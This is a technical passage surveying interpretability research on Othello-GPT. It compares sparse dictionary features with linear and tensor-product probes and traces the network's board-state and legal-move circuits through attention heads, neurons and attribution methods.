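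In a simple example, two squares, A and B, are each "mine" half the time, independently of each other. The network adds the unit vector $u_A$ to the activation when A is "mine" and the perpendicular unit vector $u_B$ when B is "mine". One dictionary has a feature for each square. Another has three features, for "A only", "B only" and "both". The feature for "both" has the decoder direction $(u_A + u_B)/\sqrt{2}$, so it needs an activation of $\sqrt{2}$ to reconstruct $u_A + u_B$.

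| Squares that are "mine" | Penalty with separate features | Penalty with combinations |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 1 |
| B only | 1 | 1 |
| both | 2 | 1.414 |
| Average | 1 | 0.854 |

The penalties are in units of $\lambda$. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, so only the penalty determines which has the lower loss, and it is about 15% lower for the combinations. The difference grows for larger groups. Five separate features that are all active have a total penalty of 5, whereas one feature for all five squares has a penalty of 2.24.

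An ordinary encoder can compute the three features. With $a$ and $b$ equal to 1 when the square is "mine" and 0 otherwise, they are

$$f_{A\,\text{only}} = \text{ReLU}(a - b), \quad f_{B\,\text{only}} = \text{ReLU}(b - a), \quad f_{\text{both}} = \sqrt{2}\,\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1).$$

The "A only" feature reads along $u_A - u_B$ but reconstructs along $u_A$. These directions differ, with a cosine of 0.71, even though the network writes the two squares along perpendicular directions.

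A dictionary that must use the same encoder and decoder direction for each feature, like the one with the F2 to F6 feature, cannot learn this exact set. But a standard dictionary also adds an offset to every reconstruction. If the offset lies at the midpoint of the four activations, the dictionary can use one feature for each of the four cases, with matching encoder and decoder directions, and the average penalty is only 0.71.

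In the three-feature dictionary, square A is always "mine" when the "A only" feature is active, but the feature is active in only half of the cases where A is "mine". Its precision is therefore 1, its recall 0.5 and its F1 score 0.67. The "both" feature has the same F1 score, and no single feature scores higher. Together the two features recover the state of A perfectly, because A is "mine" exactly when either feature is active. Coverage is 0.67 and board reconstruction is 1.

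The example shows how a dictionary can score much higher on board reconstruction than on coverage, as the Othello dictionaries did. Cao and colleagues stress that the two scores measure performance on different tasks rather than averaging one quantity in two ways. In the example, an always-on feature would also get an F1 score of 0.67 for A, so coverage could not distinguish this perfect description of the board from a useless one.

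This illustrates a possible cause but does not prove that it operates in Othello-GPT. Real squares are not independent, and the number of combinations grows quickly, reaching 243 for just five squares with three possible states each. If combining squares were the main effect, a dictionary would also need fewer than 64 active features to describe the board, but the dictionary with the best reconstruction among those Cao and colleagues compared had far more. However, the average feature in those dictionaries is active at only about 3% of positions, while a typical square is "mine" at about a quarter of them, so most features must respond to something more specific than the owner of one square.

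Some evidence comes from a tiny artificial network whose inputs always paired one of two "x" features with one of two "y" features. Researchers trained dictionaries on the network's two-dimensional activations, and the dictionaries mostly learned the pairs rather than the individual features. Critics replied that this need not count as a failure, because nothing in the activations showed which features the researchers had considered basic, and the data varied most along the directions of the pairs.

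That reply is less convincing for Othello, because the rules refer to individual squares and adding the direction for one square changes the predicted moves as the rules require. This is a reason, independent of the probe's labels, to treat squares as units, though the network may also use larger patterns.

A probe can mislead in a similar way. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) gives the example of a network that represents "red" and "triangle" as separate directions. A linear probe on their sum may seem to reveal a feature for red triangles. In the two-square example, a probe trained to detect that A and B are both "mine" would succeed along $u_A + u_B$, the same direction as the dictionary's "both" feature. The two methods would agree even though the network only wrote the squares separately.

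### Square vectors and colour vectors

A list of 192 probe directions does not show how the directions are related. For example, it does not show that "D5 is mine" and "D5 is theirs" concern the same square, or that "D5 is mine" and "E5 is mine" concern the same state. The same is true of a list of dictionary features. Lee and colleagues looked for these relations with a probe based on tensor product representations, a scheme that Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990 for storing structured information in neural networks.

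Their probe has one vector $r_s$ for each square and one vector $f_c$ for each state: mine, theirs or empty. They call the states colours. The score for colour $c$ on square $s$ is

$$\text{logit}(s, c) = r_s^{\top} M(h)\, f_c$$

where $h$ is the activation. The linear map $M$ first turns its 512 numbers into a matrix, in the main version with 52 rows and 2 columns. Multiplying this matrix by the vector for D5 leaves two numbers that describe D5. Their dot product with each colour vector then gives the three scores, and a softmax turns these into probabilities as in an ordinary probe. Every square uses the same $M$ and the same three colour vectors.

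The colour vectors need two dimensions for high accuracy. One axis of the learned vectors separates empty squares from occupied ones, and the other separates "mine" from "theirs". Nanda derived the same two distinctions from the differences between rows of a linear probe.

The tensor product probe has 56,582 parameters, about 42% fewer than the linear probe's 98,304. Much of this reduction arises because the linear probe has one more row of weights per square than it needs, since the softmax depends only on differences between logits. Without these spare rows, the linear probe would have 65,536 parameters, and the tensor product probe would be only about 14% smaller. Lee and colleagues also tested a version with separate vectors for the rows and columns of the board, which has 65,670 parameters, slightly more than the linear probe without its spare rows.

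Cao and colleagues trained a tensor product probe and a linear probe on the same data. The tensor product probe reached 99.20% accuracy and the linear probe 99.37%, so the tensor product probe made about 27% more errors.

Multiplying out the parts of the tensor product probe gives an ordinary direction for each square and colour:

$$\tilde{w}_{s,c} = M^{\top}\,\text{vec}(r_s f_c^{\top})$$

where "vec" turns the product of the two vectors into a single list of numbers. Lee and colleagues compared these directions with those of separately trained linear probes, after subtracting means. With 64 dimensions for the square vectors, they matched almost perfectly. This was to be expected, because a probe of that size can give every square its own independent pair of directions and is just another way of writing a linear probe. With 56 dimensions it no longer has room for this, and the match was still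 close.

To check that the result reflects more than redundancy among the 192 directions, they also compressed the linear probe with singular value decomposition, which finds the closest approximation of a given rank. At rank 80, which takes about as many parameters as the tensor product probe, the compressed probe was 85% accurate. It reached 99% at rank 120, which takes about 1.5 times as many parameters as the tensor product probe.

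This favours the shared structure, but the comparison is uneven. The tensor product probe was trained to predict the board labels, while singular value decomposition only approximates the weights as closely as possible. The tensor product probe's directions can also span 104 dimensions instead of 80. A linear probe trained at low rank from the start would be a fairer comparison.

Lee and colleagues also edited the board with both probes. For the tensor product probe, they replaced one colour vector with another on the chosen square and used the pseudo-inverse of $M$ to turn the difference into a change in the activation. In 1,000 test cases, both methods left almost no errors in the predicted moves, even when they changed several squares at once. The researchers tuned the edit strength separately for each test case, which makes low errors easier to achieve than with one fixed setting. Since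 plain linear directions worked too, the edits don't show that the network represents squares and colours separately, and Lee and colleagues do not claim that it does.

Neighbouring squares tend to have similar square vectors. For each square, Lee and colleagues took the vectors closest to its own, as many as the square has neighbours on the board. About 60% of these belonged to actual neighbours, compared with about 11% expected by chance. The row and column distances between two squares also explained 54% of the variance in the cosine between their vectors.

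Part of this pattern comes from the statistics of Othello boards. As a control, Lee and colleagues replaced the network's activations with artificial ones. They gave each combination of square and colour its own random vector, then added up the 64 vectors for each board. Distances on the board still explained 24% of the variance. When the boards had random, independent colours, the figure fell to 3%.

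In the control with real boards, the trained probe's square vectors have board geometry even though the writing directions have none. This supports the suspicion that Baldwin's probe for A1 included B2 because the two squares' states are related. It also means that similar reading directions for neighbouring squares are not enough to show that the network writes them along similar directions. The higher figure for Othello-GPT suggests that its activations do contain some board geometry of their own.

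This probe finds relations only between the squares and colours that the researchers specified. Training a dictionary requires no such list, but dictionary methods usually treat features as unrelated. Lee and colleagues asked whether some dictionary features represent particular pairings of components, such as a square with a colour, but they did not test this on a dictionary.

### What the data do not determine

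The tensor product probe introduces a freedom that an ordinary linear probe lacks. Any invertible matrix $Q$ can change the colour vectors if the map $M$ changes to compensate:

$$r_s^{\top} M(h)\, f_c = r_s^{\top} \left(M(h)\,Q^{-1}\right)\left(Q f_c\right)$$

The angles between the colour vectors change, although every score stays the same. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but stretching the second axis by a factor of two turns them into (1, 2) and (1, −2), which are 127 degrees apart.

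In practice, Cao and colleagues found that the angle between colour vectors ranged from 104.5 to 131.3 degrees across training runs with different random seeds, while the accuracy stayed constant. They therefore read the board from differences between scores, such as "mine" minus "theirs", which do not depend on the choice of $Q$.

The square vectors have the same freedom, so the probe's predictions do not fix the cosines between them either. The comparison with the controls is still informative because all the probes had the same design, but the 54% figure could change with the training method. Repeating the measurement over many seeds would show how stable that figure is. Multiplying out the whole probe gives directions that are safer to compare, since $Q$ cancels.

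The data don't fully determine a probe's direction. If activations never vary along some direction, adding it to the probe changes the output only by a constant, which the bias or the other weights may offset. If they vary only slightly, accuracy barely constrains the probe along that direction. Baldwin found that probes trained on different layers had somewhat different directions for the same square, and that the differences looked more like noise than structure. Still, the probe trained on layer 6 was as accurate on the early layers as the probes trained on those layers. It did worse on layers 7 and 8, where the representation itself may have changed.

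Dictionaries can differ in which features they contain, as well as in the angles of their vectors. The two dictionaries in the example reconstruct the activations equally well, but only one has a feature for square A. The activations don't determine which is right, so the choice depends on the sparsity penalty. A comparison of directions should therefore come with a comparison of behaviour, which covers the positions where a feature is active and the probe's scores there. The F2 to F6 feature's closeness to a probe direction had suggested that it responded to a single square, but examining the boards showed what it actually responded to.

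## Tracing the computation with probe directions and neurons

Researchers traced parts of Othello-GPT's computation without dictionaries, using probe directions and single neurons. Since the attention heads and MLPs only add to the residual stream, a reading along a probe direction $p$ is a sum:

$$p \cdot x^{l} = p \cdot x^{0} + \sum_{k<l}\Big(\sum_{h} p \cdot \text{Att}_{k,h} + p \cdot \text{MLP}_{k}\Big)$$

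Each term is one component's direct contribution to the probe's output for a feature such as "C4 is mine". The MLP terms can be split further into contributions from single neurons, because each neuron adds its activation times a fixed output vector. A nonlinear probe's output can't be split this way because its hidden layer mixes the contributions.

Researchers can also compare probe directions with a neuron's input weights, which suggests which squares the neuron responds to, and with its output weights, which suggests which squares it changes. Nanda saw the board directions as a way to split the problem into how the network gets from the moves to the board and how it gets from the board to the legal moves.

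### Empty squares

Emptiness is the easiest part of the board to trace, because the network only has to copy earlier moves to the current position. An attention head can do this. Apart from the attention weight, the vector that head $h$ copies forward from a move $m$ is

$$\text{PLAYED}_h(m) = \text{Emb}[m]\, V_h\, O_h$$

where Emb is the move's starting vector and $V_h$ and $O_h$ are the head's weight matrices. Nanda and colleagues calculated this vector for the heads of the first layer and compared it with the probe's "empty" direction for the same square. The cosine similarity averaged −0.862 over the 60 squares. A move on A4 therefore makes later positions receive roughly the opposite of "A4 is empty". The match is close but not complete, since a cosine of that size leaves about a quarter of the vector's squared length in other directions.

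Consistent with this account, the probe's accuracy at telling empty from occupied squares rises from 76.8% before the first attention layer to 98.9% between that layer and the first MLP.

Nanda and colleagues then checked the account on activations. They took 4,569 partial games that include a move on A4 and made a second version of each, replacing that move with another legal one. They projected each head's output onto the "A4 is empty" direction to find which heads differed between the two versions. Some differed only when one particular player had moved on A4.

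*How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a working note from a later project, traces the copying move by move. In the first layer, head 2 (counting from zero) mainly copies the previous move, and head 3 the one before it. Other heads attend further back and may copy those earlier moves, but the note presents this only as a conjecture.

The model uses a separate mechanism for the latest move. For each of the 60 playable squares, the first MLP appears to have one neuron that is active only when the latest move was on that square, and its output has a negative component along the "empty" direction. These neurons may explain the errors that remain at 98.9% accuracy before the MLP. The latest move occupies one square in 64, or 1.6% of the board, so a probe that often missed only that square would have about this accuracy.

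A probe direction can be misleading even for a property as simple as whether a square is empty. Nanda found neurons in layer 4 whose output weights lined up with the "empty" directions, and at first thought they computed which squares are empty. That seemed odd, because one attention layer should be enough to compute this. The same neurons lined up even better with the final map that produces the move scores, with a cosine of about 0.8 to 0.9. He had trained the probe after layer 6, where a high score for a square already implies that the square is empty, so the probe direction probably included part of the move-score direction.

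### Heads that follow one player's moves

Like the heads that responded to only one player's move on A4, many others attend to one player's moves. In the eight-layer network that Hazineh and colleagues trained for *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, such heads make up 63% of the heads in the first layer, 75% in the second and nearly all in the third and fourth. Their share is 87% in the fifth and sixth layers and about a quarter in the last two.

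The relative code makes this specialisation useful. The label of an unflipped disc alternates between "mine" and "theirs", so a head that averaged over all earlier positions would add the two in similar amounts, and they would largely cancel. A head that attends only to positions an odd number of moves back can reverse the label, and one that attends only to even distances can keep it.

In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025), Maar proposed that the heads use this to copy each disc's colour from earlier positions. Flips are especially useful because a head that follows one player can turn "flipped" directly into "mine" or "theirs". Maar found that the "flipped" direction had the largest effect on the ownership the heads wrote. This finding suggests a use for the flip information that Nanda and colleagues had found but could not explain.

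To measure how much this explains, Maar kept only the "flipped", "mine" and "theirs" directions of the residual stream, plus its average, and ran the attention layers on the result. Across 64,000 games, the owners read from the attention output matched those read from the full stream on 81.8% of occupied squares. With only the "flipped" direction, they matched on 76.8%. Guessing between two owners would give about 50%, so these few directions carry much of the information the heads use, but Maar calls the account a rough approximation.

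The heads' attention weights need less explanation because they hardly change from game to game. In their own smaller network, He and colleagues did analyse attention, by splitting the attention scores into contributions from pairs of dictionary features.

### Neurons for legal moves

Probe directions can help interpret individual neurons. For example, the input weights of neuron 1393 in layer 5, which first led Nanda to the relative labels, match the directions for "C0 is empty", "D1 is theirs" and "E2 is mine", with columns numbered from zero. When all three hold, C0 is a legal move, because playing there captures the disc on D1. Nearly all the neuron's high activations occurred on boards with this pattern. But many boards with the pattern gave negative activations, so the neuron must also depend on something else.

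Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, searched systematically for neurons that detect the patterns that make a move legal. Each pattern is a line of the opponent's discs between an empty square and one of the player's own discs, and they counted 1,036 of them. They found 610 neurons that each detect a group of patterns for one move with an F1 score above 0.99. The ones in layers 4 to 6 cover 75.2% of all the patterns.

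Removing the pattern neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the associated move by 1.5% on average, but changed the probability of other squares by only 0.03%. Removing those in the last layer instead raised the move's probability by 15%. Lin and colleagues suspect that the last-layer neurons suppress moves that would otherwise score too high, because training rewards equal probabilities for all legal moves.

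### Local rules for the board

The study's title refers mainly to computing who owns each disc, the harder half of the problem. Lin and colleagues believe the network adds up many separate rules, each tied to a small part of the board and usually, but not always, right. Their most detailed example comes from *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a working note that traces one square through two layers.

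In one example game, the probe gives "mine" and "theirs" about equal probability for C4 after layer 0, and correctly favours "theirs" after layer 1. Splitting the probe's reading into contributions shows that the layer-1 MLP is responsible for the change, and that neuron 421 accounts for about 37% of it. The neuron's output weights push B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". About 60% of its activation comes from the latest move being on A4, so the path from A4 through this neuron explains only about 22% of the change at C4.

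The note then follows the neuron through 50 games. After a move on A4, it is active in 44 games and inactive in the other six, in all of which B4 or C4 is still empty. The note traces the reason for the B4 case. Three attention heads carry the information that someone has played on B4. Without that signal, neuron 377 in layer 0 becomes active and suppresses neuron 421.

Under the resulting rule, if the latest move was on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the probe readings for all three squares below A4 move towards "theirs". This is a guess, since the discs below A4 flip only if another disc of the player's colour lies beyond them. In seven of the 44 games, B4 or C4 was "mine" and the neuron pushed its reading the wrong way. In most of these games, the reading became correct in a later layer, as expected if other rules correct the mistake.

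We cannot conclude from one well-traced neuron that the network computes the whole board this way. Lin and colleagues also point out that probe readings for many squares rise and fall several times over layers 0 to 4, as they would if the network were adding up many unreliable rules. They do not rule out that the network also learned a single compact algorithm.

Maar ran a more direct test, with a less favourable result. Each rule in this test described a line of discs to flip, including its direction, its length and the disc at its far end. Maar matched neurons to the rules by their average activations, then, for each move, replaced the activations of all the other neurons in the layer with their averages. If the matched neurons computed the flips, the "flipped" probe should still have identified the right squares. In most layers, it did no better than when Maar replaced the activations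 of all the neurons. It did better only in late layers, where so many neurons matched that few were replaced.

Maar takes this as mild evidence against single neurons following readable rules, and warns that the code may contain a bug. The matched neurons could also fail this test even if they work as described. If each contributes only a fraction of a change, as neuron 421 does, the few that match one flip may together be too weak to produce it.

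It is also unclear whether "heuristics" is the right word. One commenter on the post by Lin and colleagues argues that any program would look like a mass of local checks if a machine ran all its steps in parallel. On this view, the network's rules would still be an algorithm if a short description could generate all of them. The neurons for legal moves fit this view fairly well, since each pattern they detect is an exact condition from the rules of Othello. Neuron 421 fits it less well, because Lin and colleagues found that its rule does not carry over to the same arrangement of squares elsewhere on the board.

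### Fitting decision trees to neurons

Singh and colleagues automated the search for rules. They described each position by 320 yes/no facts: the three possible states of every square, the square of the latest move, and which discs had just flipped. For every MLP neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a series of yes/no questions that ends in a predicted activation. They limited each path through a tree to at most four questions, so that it reads as a short rule.

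In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%). Layers 5 and 6, where the network computes legal moves, had the most neurons that the trees explained this well. Short rules described fewer neurons in the earlier layers that compute the board.

Singh and colleagues used probe directions to check the trees. For each neuron, they compared the squares in its tree with the squares whose probe directions most resembled its input weights. The trees agreed with the weights better than two simpler methods did. When the researchers replaced the well-described neurons with their trees' predictions, the network still chose legal moves with high accuracy, but removing those neurons made accuracy drop sharply.

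They ran a finer test of whether a neuron supports a move only for the reason its tree gives. For each playable square, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column. They zeroed all the neurons whose trees respond to one pattern, then measured the effect on positions with only that pattern and on control positions with only the other.

| Effect on the legal move | All 60 squares | Control | 48 outer squares | Control |
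|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop in probability | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Falls below 10% of its former value | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Falls below 5% | 19.1% | 6.2% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| Falls below 1% | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

Singh and colleagues report that the effect is 5 to 10 times stronger than in the controls, which holds for the two strictest thresholds on the outer squares. Across all 60 squares, the ratio is between three and four, and the average drop in probability is only about twice as large as in the controls. Even on the outer squares, the move keeps more than a tenth of its probability in about two thirds of cases. The neurons contribute to the moves their trees describe, but other parts of the network evidently support the same moves.

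### Quantities without a label

All these analyses depend on properties that researchers had already named. Singh and colleagues compared neurons with five kinds of probe direction: mine, theirs, empty, flipped and just played. If a neuron responds to anything else, its weights will seem to match none of these directions, and a tree limited to the same properties will fit it badly. The 55% of layer-5 neurons that no tree fits well may include many such neurons, although some may only need longer rules.

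The probe directions also explain only part of neuron 1393, accounting for 64% of its input weights by Nanda's rough estimate. The rest could come from a property nobody has probed for, or from inaccuracies in the probe directions.

The network's structure gives reason to expect unnamed quantities in the early layers. The board is complete only around layer 4 or 5. When layer 2 computes the board after move 20, its attention heads can read only what layers 0 and 1 produced for the earlier moves. The network must therefore build each board from partly computed information about earlier positions, as another commenter on the post by Lin and colleagues points out. These intermediate results need not correspond to the state of any square, so a researcher might not think to train a probe for them.

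alfredclwong (2025), an independent researcher, likewise observed that the known circuits mostly cover the last part of the computation, from the finished board to the moves. He suspected that the network uses further features to compute the board in the first place.

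## Tracing the computation with dictionary features

The dictionaries that He and colleagues trained on their 6-layer network let them trace quantities nobody had named in advance. They picked a feature that was active in a game and calculated which earlier features had made it active. They could then repeat the calculation for those features, in principle all the way back to the moves.

Researchers usually find such chains by patching, changing one part of the activations during a run and measuring the effect on a later part. This is slow with many features because each one needs its own run. The change can also produce activations that never occur in real games, and other parts of the network may compensate and hide its effect. He and colleagues instead calculate the contributions from the activations of an ordinary run.

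### Writing the residual stream as a sum of features

Because the residual stream adds up the move's starting vector and the outputs of the earlier modules (attention layers and MLPs), a dictionary for each of them turns the stream at move $j$ into a sum of features:

$$x_j \approx \sum_{m}\sum_{k} c^{m}_{k,j}\, d^{m}_{k}$$

Here $m$ runs over the earlier modules, $c^m_{k,j}$ is the activation of feature $k$ of module $m$ at move $j$, and $d^m_k$ is its decoder direction.

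Dictionaries trained on the stream itself would not give this sum, because each layer's dictionary would have its own vectors. A single dictionary for all layers would avoid the mismatch, but activations have different distributions at different layers, which would affect the features.

They also considered the hidden layers of the MLPs. In this network, these layers are four times as wide as the MLP output, so a dictionary scaled up to match would have about 16 times as many weights. Some of its features might also have no effect on the residual stream, because the map from the hidden layer to the output discards some directions.

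The remaining nonlinear step before each module is LayerNorm, which divides the stream vector by its standard deviation. This divisor depends on all the features at once. He et al. fix it at the value it had in the run, which leaves the network's result unchanged and gives each feature a definite share of that result.

### What a head copies and where it looks

An attention head has two circuits, which He and colleagues trace separately. The OV circuit, named after the head's output and value matrices, determines what the head copies from an earlier move. The QK circuit, named after the query and key matrices, determines how much attention the head gives each move.

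For the OV circuit, take a feature $Y$ in the dictionary of an attention layer. Its activation at move $i$, before the ReLU, is approximately

$$\tilde{w}_{Y,i} \approx b_Y + \sum_{h}\sum_{j}\sum_{m,k} A^{h}_{ij}\; e_Y\, W_O^{h} W_V^{h}\; c^{m}_{k,j}\, d^{m}_{k}$$

where $e_Y$ is the feature's encoder direction, $b_Y$ is its offset, and $A^h_{ij}$ is the share of attention that head $h$ at move $i$ gives to move $j$. Each term in the sum is the contribution of one earlier feature, at one move, through one head. If the head gives half its attention to move 7, an earlier feature has an activation of 2 there, and $e_Y W_O^h W_V^h d_k^m$ equals 1.5, the contribution is 0.5 × 2 × 1.5 = 1.5. The formula uses the decoder direction of the earlier feature and the encoder direction of the later one, so tracing a chain requires both directions of every feature in the middle.

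The attention shares $A^h_{ij}$ are constants in this formula. It therefore explains what a head moved but not why the head attended to that move. For that, He and colleagues split the attention score, the number the network calculates for each pair of moves before converting the scores into shares:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j \approx \sum_{p}\sum_{q} c_{p,i}\, c_{q,j}\; d_p^{\top}\, W_Q^{\top} W_K\, d_q$$

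Each term now corresponds to a pair of features, $p$ at the later move and $q$ at the earlier one. A large term means the head tends to attend from positions with feature $p$ to positions with feature $q$.

The softmax sets the attention each move gets according to how its score differs from the scores of all the other moves. Two moves with scores of 3 and 1 get 88% and 12% of the attention, and so do two moves with scores of 13 and 11. A pair of features can therefore add a lot to one score without affecting attention, if it adds the same amount to all the others. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method explains single scores but not their relative strength.

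### Holding an MLP's gates fixed

MLPs are harder to split because their neurons respond nonlinearly. He and colleagues use a method they call Approximate Direct Contribution (ADC). It works for activation functions that multiply their input $z$ by a gate $\sigma(z)$, as ReLU, GELU and SiLU all do. For ReLU, the gate is 1 when the input is positive and 0 otherwise. ADC keeps every gate at the value it had in the actual run, which makes the rest of the calculation linear:

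$$\text{ADC}(c_k d_k) = e_Y W_{\text{out}} \big( (W_{\text{in}}\, c_k d_k) \cdot \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\, x) \big)$$

$W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ are the MLP's input and output weights, and the dot multiplies each neuron's input by its gate.

Consider an MLP with two ReLU neurons and two active input features, A and B. The activation of a later feature $Y$ increases by the output of neuron 1 and decreases by the output of neuron 2.

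| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input from A | 2 | −2 |
| Input from B | 1 | 1 |
| Total input | 3 | −1 |
| Gate | 1 | 0 |
| Output | 3 | 0 |
| Effect on $Y$ | +3 | 0 |

The activation of $Y$ is 3. ADC attributes 2 of this to A and 1 to B, the amounts they add to the neuron whose gate is open.

Removing A from the input would reduce $Y$ from 3 to 0, because neuron 1 would output 1 and neuron 2 would become active and also output 1. By this measure, A is responsible for the whole activation, but ADC attributes only two thirds to it. ADC ignores A's suppression of neuron 2 because that neuron's gate is closed. He et al. acknowledge this weakness. They argue that suppression alone can only raise a feature up to a limit set by constant terms, so most features that are strongly active should also have contributors that ADC can find.

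ADC can fail completely on an OR gate, a neuron arrangement that responds when at least one of two inputs is present. One way to build it is

$$c = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$$

If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0, the ReLU's input is 0 and its gate is closed, so ADC attributes nothing to $a$ and everything to the constant 1, although removing $a$ would lower $c$ from 1 to 0. If both inputs are 1, removing either one changes nothing, so patching one feature at a time also reveals no cause. He et al. suspect an OR gate in the one failure they show, a feature in the fifth MLP whose activation ADC traced mainly to the constant offsets of two dictionaries.

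### A local board assembled from three moves

He and colleagues' main example is a randomly chosen game in which White plays the eighth move, on B5, and flips the black disc on C4, which lies between B5 and a white disc on D3. Columns are numbered from 1 here, as in the starting position described earlier, but the paper's figures number them inconsistently, so C4 appears as c-3 in one and c-2 in another. This description uses the actual colours because the paper uses "mine" for the player who has just moved, whereas mine/theirs labels usually refer to the player about to move.

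The most active feature in the attention layer of layer 2 (the third layer, since they count from zero) represented a pattern of six squares, with white discs on C4, D3 and D5 and black discs on C3, D4 and E5. Its three largest contributors were features of the previous layer's MLP, at three different moves:

| Source | Discs represented there | Owner, from the source move's player | Owner, from White's side at move 8 | Main head |
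|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move 6, White | D3 white | own | own | 5 |
| Move 7, Black | C3, D4, E5 black | own | opponent's | 2 |
| Move 8, White | C4, D5 white | own | own | 5 |

The network has to reverse the owner when it copies discs from Black's move, but not from White's. Head 5 copies from White's moves and head 2 from Black's. He and colleagues infer from the attention patterns that one head generally handles the current player's moves and the other handles the opponent's. In each row, the main head provides 105% to 113% of the total that the contributor adds through the layer, which exceeds 100% because the other heads' small contributions partly cancel the main head's.

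The circuit also shows how a shallow network can avoid replaying the game. At move 8, layer 2 combines parts of the board state that layer 1 computed at moves 6 and 7 with an update from move 8. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* uses probe directions to describe much the same process in the larger network, which copies colours from earlier positions. Because the two accounts come from different networks and methods, together they make the general mechanism more credible than either would alone.

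Copying from earlier boards can bring in outdated information. C4 was black after move 7 and white after move 8, so anything the heads copy about C4 from move 7 is wrong, and the update from move 8 has to outweigh it. He and colleagues suspect that some illegal predictions occur when the update is too weak to do this. They left the idea for later work, partly because they considered their dictionaries too poor to test it.

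The three contributors in the table make up only a small part of the feature's activation, though He and colleagues do not say how small. They report that most of the remaining contributors have the same or nearly the same meanings as these three, because the network stores the information redundantly even though they trained it without dropout. If so, the three rows describe three groups of features, and the circuit is more complete than the small share suggests. Confirming this would require listing the features in each group and adding up their contributions, which is a large task with about 1,000 active features in each residual stream.

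### Three discs in a line

The contributor from move 8 represents C4 as white, so the network represents the flip by the end of layer 1. To find out how, He and colleagues applied ADC to this feature. The three largest contributors were first-layer attention features for the white disc placed on D3 at move 6, the black disc placed on C4 at move 7 and the white disc placed on B5 at move 8. These discs form the white-black-white line that captures C4. He and colleagues conclude that the MLP works as an AND gate, detecting the flip when all three features are present.

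This trace extends the previous one by one step. The three discs activate the flip feature in layer 1, which helps activate the six-square pattern in layer 2. Identifying the intermediate steps did not require a trained probe.

The contributions are consistent with an AND gate but do not establish one. Suppose three inputs are each 1 when present and 0 when absent. An AND gate could compute $\text{ReLU}(a + b + c - 2)$, which is 1 when all three are present and 0 otherwise. A plain sum, $\text{ReLU}(a + b + c)$, is 3 when all three are present. ADC attributes 1 to each input in both cases. Removing one input would distinguish the two, because the AND gate's output would fall to 0 and the sum only to 2, but He and colleagues do not report such a test.

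They also argue that particular heads in the first attention layer supply the discs' colours. Their evidence is that heads 6 and 7 both contribute to one of the three features, while only head 7 contributes to the other two. This is weak evidence, because head 7 contributes to features for both players' moves, and which head is active cannot by itself indicate the colour. Head 7 could instead copy information about when each move was played, from which the network can usually infer who played it.

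The first attention layer can read only the moves and their positions, so it can represent who placed a disc but not whether the disc has flipped since. A circuit that relies on this layer alone would fail if the disc on D3 had changed colour between moves 6 and 8, which it did not do in this game. The circuit may therefore be one of many local rules that usually work, as *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* proposes for the larger network. The other half of the flip feature, the white disc on D5, also remains unexplained.

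Researchers have also traced flips to the MLP of layer 1 in the larger network. Cao and colleagues summarise the earlier finding as a circuit in which a neuron there becomes active after a capturing move and changes the represented colour of the captured discs. Neuron 421, the best-documented neuron of this kind, doesn't respond to the colour of the disc at the far end of the line. The feature in the smaller network appears to depend on that colour, at least in the game He and colleagues examined. More games are needed to tell whether the two networks use different rules or whether the dictionary feature combines several neurons that each implement part of the rule.

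### A head that follows the opponent

The QK formula helps explain how attention heads distinguish the two players' moves. Earlier studies had found such heads by looking at attention patterns. He et al. examined a layer 1 head that attends to the opponent's moves. They took its attention score from the 15th token, a black move, to the white move just before it, and split that score into contributions from pairs of features.

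These are moves 15 and 14, or tokens 14 and 13 counting from zero, as the paper's figure seems to do. The largest pairs combined evidence that the later move was Black's with evidence that the earlier one was White's. For both moves, the evidence came from the position embedding (a learned vector for each place in the list) and from layer 0 features that indicate who made the current move.

He and colleagues leave out the particular game because the head shows the same pattern in general. This case is therefore the broadest of their three, although they split only one score. The explanation also predicts that if the game records omit passes, a head that relies on position should follow the wrong player after a pass, because position indicates the player only as long as the two take turns. He and colleagues did not test this prediction, but doing so would be a simple check on the circuit.

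### How well the attributions hold up

The only quantitative test compares ADC with direct patching, in which He and colleagues removed one earlier feature and reran only the module under study. They took 10 games and the three most active features in each of the six MLPs, 180 features in all. For each one, they listed the five largest contributors according to each method and calculated the intersection over union, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The average was 0.68. Two lists of five with four features in common score 4/6, or 0.67, so the lists typically shared about four of their five features.

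This is good agreement given how many features are active at once, so ADC is a reasonable shortcut for finding the main contributors to strongly active features. The score doesn't account for the order or size of the contributions, and it doesn't cover weakly active features, for which suppression may matter more.

He and colleagues did not test the attention formulas separately. They expect the formulas to match direct patching exactly, because the formulas are linear once the attention shares are fixed, but a match would only confirm the arithmetic. In the real network, removing a feature can also change where the heads attend and how LayerNorm rescales the stream. The LayerNorm effect can be substantial. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) cites a study of language models in which LayerNorm accounted for about 30% of the compensation that followed the removal of important attention heads.

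He and colleagues report no interventions on the three circuits. To test the flip, one could remove the feature for the white disc on D3 and check whether the network then represents C4 as black and predicts the moves that are legal on that board. Edits along probe directions have passed this kind of test thousands of times. The dictionary circuits describe more of the computation, but there is much less evidence that the steps they describe affect the predicted moves.

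The choice of examples limits the results further. He and colleagues say they present representative cases with clean structure and do not claim a general understanding of the network. They also recommend their method as an efficient alternative to removing features, without claiming that it is clearly better. They estimate that the computation it requires grows with the number of features at the same rate as that of direct patching. The method saves computation relative to patching that reruns the whole network.

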